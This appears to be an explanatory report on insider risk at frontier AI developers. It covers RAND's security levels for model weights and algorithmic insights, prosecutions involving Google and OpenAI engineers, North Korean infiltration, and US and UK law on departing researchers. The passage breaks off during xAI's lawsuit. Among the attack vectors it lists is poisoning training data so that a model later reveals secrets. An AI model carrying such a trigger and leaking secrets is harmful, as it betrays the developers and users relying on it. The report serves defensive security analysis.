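# Insider risk at frontier AI developers: staff, contractors and cloud providers

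## What an insider is and what AI developers have to protect

Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will harm it, on purpose or by accident. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold two things that rivals and foreign governments would like to have. One is the trained model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. The other is the knowledge of how to build such models, which security researchers call algorithmic insights. This knowledge is partly in code and documents and partly in people's heads. Researchers, engineers, contractors and data centre technicians handle one or the other in their ordinary work.

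Much of the public analysis of the problem comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out how an attacker might steal a model's weights and what it would take to stop the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also published by RAND, applied the same method to algorithmic know-how.

### Who counts as an insider

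*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), broadly defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. Because the definition depends on authorisation, a cleaner with a badge for the server room is an insider whatever their intentions, but a burglar who breaks into the room is not.

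Some specialists define insiders by behavior rather than access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which excludes employees who never do so. This definition suits the study of past cases but is less useful for planning, because a company can list who has access but not who will betray its trust. The access-based definition also extends easily to firms, which matters for developers that rent their computers from another company.

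Insiders differ in why they cause harm and in who is behind them. A malicious insider acts for their own reasons, such as money, a cause or a grudge; CISA mentions staff who want to "get even" over a missed promotion. A recruited insider causes harm for an outsider who has paid or persuaded them. A coerced insider acts under an outsider's threats, and the outsider may create the leverage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who talk a person into what seems a small infraction, then reveal that it was serious and threaten to expose them. A planted insider intended harm before applying for the job, and a capable adversary may have trained them to be a strong candidate. Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA separates the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them, from people who have an accident, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address.

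People move between these kinds, and someone who began by taking money may carry on out of fear. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Infiltrators may be undercounted, though, because a well-trained plant is presumably harder to catch than an angry employee. Martin and Mercer also judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, could do the most harm.

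Definitions of an insider differ on whether former employees count. Under CISA's "has or had" wording, an engineer who resigned last month is still an insider, even though she no longer has a badge or an account. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's narrower definition, quoted in the guidance page *Insider Threat Mitigation*, covers "any person with authorized access" and doesn't mention past access. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), part of a vocabulary that security analysts use to record breaches, goes further and lists former employees as external, in the same category as criminal groups and acts of God. The broader definition makes more sense for an AI developer, because a former engineer still knows the methods the company authorised her to learn, and no administrator can revoke that knowledge.

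By the test of authorised access, a cloud provider and its technicians are both insiders. A technician may never have met anyone from the developer whose models the provider hosts, but can physically reach the machines that run them. CISA treats contractors and vendors as insiders, under the heading of third-party threats, while VERIS classes a hosting provider as a "partner", neither internal nor external. The label matters because it affects who takes responsibility. The developer usually cannot screen or supervise the technician, but the technician's employer can.

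An outsider who logs in with a stolen staff password looks like an employee to the company's software. They are not an insider, because nobody authorised them, though the employee whose password was stolen may be a careless one. RAND points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders, since a system that limits what a researcher's account can copy will also limit a thief using that account. But background checks do nothing to stop an outside hacker, whom the company has no chance to vet.

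### The weights and the know-how

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is good, so they hold the results of the developer's spending on chips, data and research. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the way it arranges its calculations. Running a model at the time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that such models process), and a competent engineer might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly,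 and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Weights are a single digital object, which helps the defender because a company can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. Most people who use a model at work do not need to read the weights, so software can give them the model's answers without letting them access the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better way of cleaning data or the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to make a model more helpful. Others make finished models cheaper or faster to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data, computing power and anything already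 public, unless a company has built the public idea into a proprietary implementation.

They are valuable because they save computing power. According to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Developers were also increasing the computing power used in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, so together the two gains multiplied effective computing power more than tenfold a year.

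How hard an insight is to guard depends on its size, how many people need to know it, how it is stored and whether outsiders can observe it. One person can memorise a trick that takes a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines. Fewer people could leak a technique that only a small research team needs to know than one that every engineer must apply. Spies need different methods to steal a design document, a slide shown to executives and an idea that exists only in a researcher's memory. Competitors could see the idea of a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering, once such models existed. But a subtle adjustment to training may leave no visible trace in the product, so somebody who wants it has to get it from inside the developer.

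How much a thief would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. A transferable technique works across many models and kinds of hardware, while a niche one may be useless to anyone else. Shelf life is how long the insight gives an advantage before something better replaces it or another group finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can range from a few weeks to years.

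Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's central idea, the attention mechanism, is compact, and participants in their workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight also tends to exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, so securing the code protects only one of these copies.

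Model weights take far longer to transfer than a written description of a training method. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so one terabyte is a modest size for a weights file. Sending one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) over a connection that carries one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. A page describing a training method has perhaps 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and takes about a fortieth of a second to send over the same connection. A person could read it aloud in three or four minutes.

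The 93-day figure assumes the slow connection. At one gigabit per second, the same file can be copied out in a little over two hours, and someone who can plug a drive into the right machine does not need the network at all. Size protects weights only if the company restricts both how fast data can leave the machines that hold them and who has physical access to those machines. RAND's stronger measures include a hardware-enforced limit on output rate, but this would not prevent the theft of the page of text.

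### Scales of attack and defence

How much security is enough depends on the adversary. RAND sorts adversaries into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes defences against the class with the same number. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these adversary classes and defined a parallel set of levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for defending algorithmic insights.

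| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Aim of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely to stop most |
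| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3: likely to stop them |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

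The budget rises unevenly across the levels, with hundredfold increases from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND is also less confident about the top security level, saying only that someone could plausibly claim it works. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

A disgruntled researcher lacks the ten people and million dollars of the gang in OC3, but has access, which the gang lacks when it starts. RAND put the two in the same category because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. As a result, a company that has reached SL2 by following good industry practice across the board still has no defence designed with its own staff in mind. RAND acknowledges this gap and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

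The scheme works less well for insiders backed by a state. A researcher paid by a foreign intelligence service combines the access of OC3 with the money, patience and tradecraft of OC4 or OC5. The scale allows for this, since each class includes the capacities of those below it. But only insiders who act alone or for a backer with modest resources fit in OC3, so SL3 may not be enough against those Martin and Mercer consider most dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore see SL4, where strict partitions limit how much any one person can reach, as the main defence against planted operatives.

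A developer need not aim for the same level of protection for all its assets. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this reasonable, but they decline to say which insights deserve protection.

### Where the rankings come from

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts there, and four were independent specialists who had worked at such companies. The rest were security experts from government and industry, including two specialists in insider threats. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of reaching the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it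 was for each class of adversary, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. They disagreed widely about the feasibility of particular human intelligence methods (spying through people), but agreed that insiders in general were a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it.

The study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 had a smaller panel. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person over two days and ten by worksheet. The team also held eight 45-minute interviews. Participants judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could mitigate it. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and compared attackers' capability with the strength of the defences, to find levels they had set too low or too high.

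The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new. The new ones are the risk from former employees; elicitation, in which an adversary draws out information through seemingly innocent conversation; surveillance from outside a building; surveillance from inside it; reading over someone's shoulder; and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The first five depend on people remembering information, talking, or working where others can see or hear them, and none of the six would be much use for stealing a terabyte of data.

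The expert participants consistently ranked human intelligence first among the categories of threat. They were often thinking of employees who reveal something by accident, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress slips in casual conversations, conference talks and social settings. The participants also judged several attacks feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000, including those involving former employees. These attacks need little skill because they exploit failures by the defender's staff or in its procedures.

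The ranking is a summary of opinion, and the mix of people on the panel could easily have influenced it. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks. Only one came from AI research and one from AI safety. That is thin, given that working researchers are best placed to answer some of the central questions (how much of a method a ten-minute conversation gives away, how soon a rival would have found it anyway). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that opinion on costly physical protections split by background, with intelligence veterans mostly calling them essential and some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubting that they were worth the money. The 2024 panel, with 18 of its 32 members drawn from present or former staff of frontier AI companies, is better balanced, and it reached a similar view of insiders.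 But the two studies share a framework and two authors, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Incident data give a different picture. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches across all industries from November 2024 to October 2025. Privilege misuse, in which people abuse access they legitimately hold, accounts for 3% of them, compared with 7% and 8% in the two previous editions. Internal actors of every sort appear in 12%, according to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. Much of the difference between 3% and 12% is presumably honest error.

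These numbers do not refute the experts. Verizon classifies incidents with VERIS, which counts former employees as outsiders and cloud providers as partners, so CISA's definition would give a higher insider share. Ransomware features in 48% of the breaches, and ransomware gangs have little reason to seek out researchers at conferences. Most importantly, the data include only confirmed breaches, and a conversation leaves no log. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat the workshop's ranking as a measure of frequency. The experts said which routes they feared most for one unusual kind of asset. Neither the workshop nor Verizon's data shows how often insiders at AI companies leak insights.

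### What a stolen insight is worth

The two assets also differ in what a thief can do with them. Someone who steals weights can run or adapt the model immediately, with no further research. A stolen insight produces nothing by itself, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary would have had no new model to deploy, but could have used the technique to make each generation of its own language models much more usable.

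This only holds for an adversary who has models to improve. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a training recipe is of little direct use without computing power, data and engineers skilled enough to carry it out. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of clever methods making up for scarcer chips, and do not present it as a theft, but their figures show that it also had a lot of equipment. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

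Stolen secrets are also worth less if the thief would soon have discovered them independently. Suppose a thief took everything that a leading developer had learned in the past two months, and would have caught up unaided two months later. If the amount of computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the theft cuts the thief's computing needs by about 16% for those two months (2 to the power of −2/8 is 0.84). With a lead of eight months, the saving is half. These figures are averages across a field, and a single breakthrough could be worth far more, but they suggest that the age of a secret matters nearly as much as its content. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure the damage from any particular theft, so their study does not establish how much protection a given insight deserves.

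A thief who lacks the resources to use a stolen insight can still sell it to someone who has them. The likely buyers are large AI developers and the governments of countries that have such developers. These adversaries also have the most money to spend on recruiting insiders.

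## Employees who are recruited, coerced or planted

An insider may act alone, or an outsider may recruit, coerce or plant them. These four cases tend to end in the same act, such as copying files, but they begin differently, so the employer has a different chance of noticing each one.

### Taking secrets unprompted

An employee who acts alone already has access to what they take, and needs only a buyer or a business in which to use it. Because no outsider has approached or paid them, colleagues have nothing odd to report. The employer's first real chance to detect the theft comes when the employee copies something, and there may be another when the employee tries to profit from it.

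In the best-documented case at an AI developer, Google took 19 months to discover that an engineer, Linwei Ding, had copied its confidential files. Google had hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models, and his job gave him legitimate access to their designs. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he moved more than 500 files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. They described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds from other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The department's statement after the trial, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, does not list model weights among the stolen material, but counts more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, meaning information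 that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Ding seems to have started on his own. His uploads began before June 2022, when the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer on about $14,800 a month, though the two may have talked earlier. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

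Google logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to the staff who worked on them, and compared where people logged in with where they used their badges. But Ding copied the files in a roundabout way that the transfer monitoring did not catch, and another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. About three days later Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before, and it searched his network history only after that. The search found the older uploads, and it would presumably have found them three weeks earlier, when the investigator questioned him. In the meantime, according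 to evidence at the trial, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that nobody at the trial had tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government or shown that Ding meant to give it the secrets. Ding did apply to a state-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023, months after the copying at issue. Press reports that still describe the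 case as theft on China's behalf are out of date.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

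### Payment, persuasion and threats

Recruiting an employee takes more work, because the adversary has to find out who can reach the material, approach that person without alarming them, learn what would persuade them, and arrange a way to receive what they take. The early steps usually happen away from the office, where only the employee can see them. An employee who reports an oddly inquisitive new friend or a generous consulting offer lets the company act before it has lost anything. If nobody reports the approach, the company has to look for unusual copying, and perhaps for unexplained money.

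Saudi Arabia recruited Ahmad Abouammo while he worked at Twitter, now called X. In 2022 a jury found him guilty of spying for the kingdom, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about its critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. They alleged that in early 2015 he repeatedly opened the account of one prominent critic, where he could see the person's email address and telephone number, as Paul reported in *Former Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudis pleads not guilty*. Prosecutors also charged a second former employee, who had left the country, and a man who had worked for the Saudi royal family. The case shows that a government will pay for quite ordinary access to user information, which support staff at an AI developer may also have.

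A threat needs leverage, which the adversary can create or find (a debt, an affair, relatives in a country whose government is making the threat). A coerced employee knows from the first threat that something is wrong, while one recruited through flattery may not realise for months. The first threat is therefore the best time for a defender to learn of the coercion, but only if the employee expects to be helped rather than fired for reporting it. None of the cases in this section clearly involved a threat, but this is only weak evidence that threats are rare, since people under threat have strong reasons to keep quiet.

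### The recording device at OpenAI

An unresolved criminal case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether an employee was recruited, coerced, planted or none of these. All the claims about the accused below are allegations, and he has pleaded not guilty.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors allege that an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 installed it. He was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

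A team that sweeps OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found the recorder, as Khaleej Times reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Cameras elsewhere had filmed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. Prosecutors say it filmed him on 5 October, apparently checking the spot where the recorder had been. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a second recorder, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings*. OpenAI reduced his access in stages and, in coordination with the FBI, fired him on 9 October, the day of his arrest. The company said it had no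 indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have charged the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with theft or acting for a foreign state. In a filing of 18 October, they said he had been in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They said he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, as The Straits Times reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They did not say whether the royal had told him to record anything, according to CNBC's reading of the filing, cited in Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026).

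On 23 November prosecutors added that investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. The Straits Times's *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many of these touched on what "may be trade secrets". His phone contained a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. The recordings totalled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the recording had gone on for weeks before the sweep.

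Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. An employee with friends in Saudi technology circles could have innocent reasons for such searches, even if they look like a warning sign in hindsight. Investigating every unusual search would take too much of a company's time.

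His lawyers reply that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that he let investigators examine his phone. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and argue that prosecutors have produced no evidence he acted for Saudi intelligence. On the prosecutors' account, he may have acted for somebody else, or alone in the hope of a better job.

Chhabria, who is also hearing this case, said in November that he was concerned about keeping the engineer in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. By 3 December the engineer was free on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors were asking the judge to revoke it, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial will start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

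### Placed before hiring

Planting an employee is slow and difficult. The adversary must find or train someone good enough to win a competitive job, then wait while that person earns access. After that, the plant can behave impeccably and take only what the job already lets them see, so pre-hire checks are the employer's best chance of catching them.

North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn wages for the state. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

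Some of these workers do more than collect a salary. KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The new hire's laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company's security software detected it. In June 2025 US prosecutors alleged that someone in another such scheme had accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

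Employers can stop most false applicants from North Korea by meeting new staff in person and checking where their laptops go. Neither step would stop a planted employee who uses their real name, has a real degree and lives in San Francisco. The North Korean cases show that false applicants get through ordinary hiring in large numbers, but they don't show how many well-prepared agents get through, or whether any work at a frontier AI developer.

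### How common it is

The public cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they exclude any that went undetected. Besides the Google and OpenAI cases, prosecutors in 2026 charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Prosecutors also allege that the engineers sent confidential data to places including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

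Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that for every person caught there are half a dozen more, which would mean companies catch about one spy in seven. He gave no data in the article, and people who sell protection have an incentive to overestimate the threat.

The Ding case suggests that detection depends partly on luck. Google found the old uploads because he made new ones and then pitched his company on stage. If he had stopped in May 2023 and kept quiet, Google might never have looked. Detected cases are likely to over-represent people who copy files in bulk or leave equipment behind, and to miss those who only pass on information in conversation. The list of known cases may be short because many thefts go undetected or because such thefts are rare, and public evidence does not settle which.

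The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment prepared for governments, reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None has been confirmed in the cases that have come to light since. OpenAI says it has no sign that the accused engineer accessed any weights. The Indian Express reported that outside security researchers broke into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI says the code repository they reached does not hold its weights, and the data that Anthropic listed did not include any.

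RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks, but these involved copies that Meta and Mistral had already given to selected outsiders. The leaks apparently came from among these recipients, who count as insiders because they had authorised access. Although no theft has been confirmed, some may have gone undetected, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a thief who runs the model privately gives the owner little reason to look.

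### Warnings and counter-intelligence staff

OpenAI was already warning employees before the arrest to expect approaches from outsiders. In one training scenario, a spy repeatedly turns up at a San Francisco playground with a child, makes small talk with an OpenAI employee and asks about work. Trainers have also warned that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafes or attempt seduction, Mint reported. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to fit screen protectors for public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

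This advice suits cases where an outsider has to approach an employee. It can reach employees before anyone asks them for information, when they have nothing to lose by reporting the approach. It will not deter someone who has already decided to steal, or a plant, who will receive the same training. It may still help their colleagues recognise suspicious behaviour. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge several times to make it look as if he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. An intern who understood why someone might ask for that could have reported it a month before Google found out. The companies have published no evidence of how often staff report approaches or whether training changes that.

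The companies are also hiring people who used to catch or run spies. Counter-intelligence jobs, which involve detecting and preventing espionage, are new at frontier AI developers, according to the labour-data firm Revelio Labs. *Help wanted*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, reports that most pay between $200,000 and about $500,000. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. Anthropic has added a former deputy director of the CIA to its national security advisory council.

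Security staff have less power over executives than over other employees, though executives know the most about strategy and are attractive targets for blackmail. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk that a spy will compromise an executive, because it sounds like a James Bond film. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, noted that a security team cannot veto what executives do in their private lives.

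Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came to believe leaders cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026, a month before the sweep, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

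## When employees change jobs

People who build AI models at one company often go on to build them at another. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in its 2025 report on technology workers that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Developers do not publish turnover figures for the researchers who know their most sensitive methods.

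Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count former employees as an attack vector, but the beneficiary is usually a competitor that hires the person openly and lawfully, rather than a spy.

### Files, remembered secrets and skill

Departing employees may take files, such as code, documents or a prototype. Copying these usually leaves a trace, and the company can demand them back. Employees may also remember specific secrets, such as the mixture of data used to train a model. They all take general skills, such as the ability to sense why a training run has gone wrong, which belong to them rather than to the employer.

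The English Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). A sales manager had left a firm that sold fresh chickens from vans and set up a rival, using what he knew of its customers, routes and prices. The court allowed this because, although he had to keep such information confidential while he worked there, his duty after leaving covered only trade secrets and similarly sensitive information.

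An AI researcher's skill is hard to separate from the secrets she remembers from a former employer. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a team that tries 40 ways of making large training runs more stable, and 37 of them fail. She resigns and joins a rival, taking no files with her. In her second week, her new team proposes one of the failed methods, and she says she would try something else first. If each test costs $200,000 in computing and the team would otherwise have run all 37, her advice could eventually save it $7.4 million.

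The researcher who voiced doubts about some of the 37 methods may have disclosed a secret or simply used good judgement, and she would have said the same thing in either case. Any experienced researcher would doubt some of the methods, and she probably cannot tell which of her doubts come from her old employer's experiments. Keeping quiet would not solve the problem, because she also chooses her own experiments. To avoid using what she knows, she would have to run tests that she expects to fail.

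She may not even realise that the failures are secret. People rarely mark a failed experiment as confidential, and she may have learned of half of them over lunch. She would also be free to discuss any that have since been published. But companies do claim such knowledge as a trade secret. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed against OpenAI, lists among Apple's trade secrets the "negative know-how" of approaches that its engineers tested and rejected.

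### What the law protects

Under the main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to protect it. To show that it did so, Apple cites signed confidentiality agreements, yearly training, locked buildings, code names and access limited to staff who need it. The Act does not require owners to label each secret, so a departing employee can have one without realizing it is a secret.

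Merely knowing a trade secret is lawful. The owner has to show misappropriation, which means someone acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of confidence, or disclosed or used it without permission. That person must also have known, or had reason to know, about the wrongdoing or the duty. Independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out a method by studying the finished product) are lawful.

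The researcher's old employer would therefore have to identify its secret, show that she disclosed or used it, and show that she had reason to know she shouldn't. To win against her new employer, it would also have to show what that company knew. A trained model doesn't come with a list of the methods used to build it, so much of the evidence is in the new employer's internal records. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, expects proof of use to be among the hardest questions in these cases.

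A court can step in before anyone uses the secret. According to CCN's *Elon Musk*, the Act allows orders against actual or "threatened" misappropriation. But it does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of a threat, not merely on what the person knows.

### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete agreement is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. Most American states enforce reasonable ones, at least for some workers. California, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has refused to do so since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court declined to add an exception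 for narrow restraints, holding that the law protects people's freedom to pursue the work of their choice. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

Some employers without a non-compete agreement have tried to block an employee's move under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. They argue that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee cannot avoid using the former employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted this argument and upheld an order that for several months kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete on someone who had never agreed to one.

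The doctrine would apply to the researcher who remembers 37 failures, since she cannot forget them. In California she can start her new job right away, but she still has to keep her old employer's secrets because the state enforces confidentiality agreements. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they brought along would be a problem.

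British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonable. British employers also use garden leave, a paid notice period that the employee spends away from work. The employer normally needs a contract clause that allows this. If a researcher with a six-month notice period resigns in January, the company can cut off her access and keep her at home on pay. She is still its employee, so she cannot join a competitor until July. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was holding some British staff to paid restrictions of up to a year.

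During garden leave, the secrets a researcher remembers become outdated. At the average rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the methods she knew when she left will need about 1.7 times as much computing as the best current ones after six months, and 2.8 times as much after a year. The delay also harms the researcher, because her own knowledge of the field falls behind. Companies in California can't easily use garden leave, since most employees there may resign without notice.

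### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It accused him of copying secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said that he had resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, and that he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

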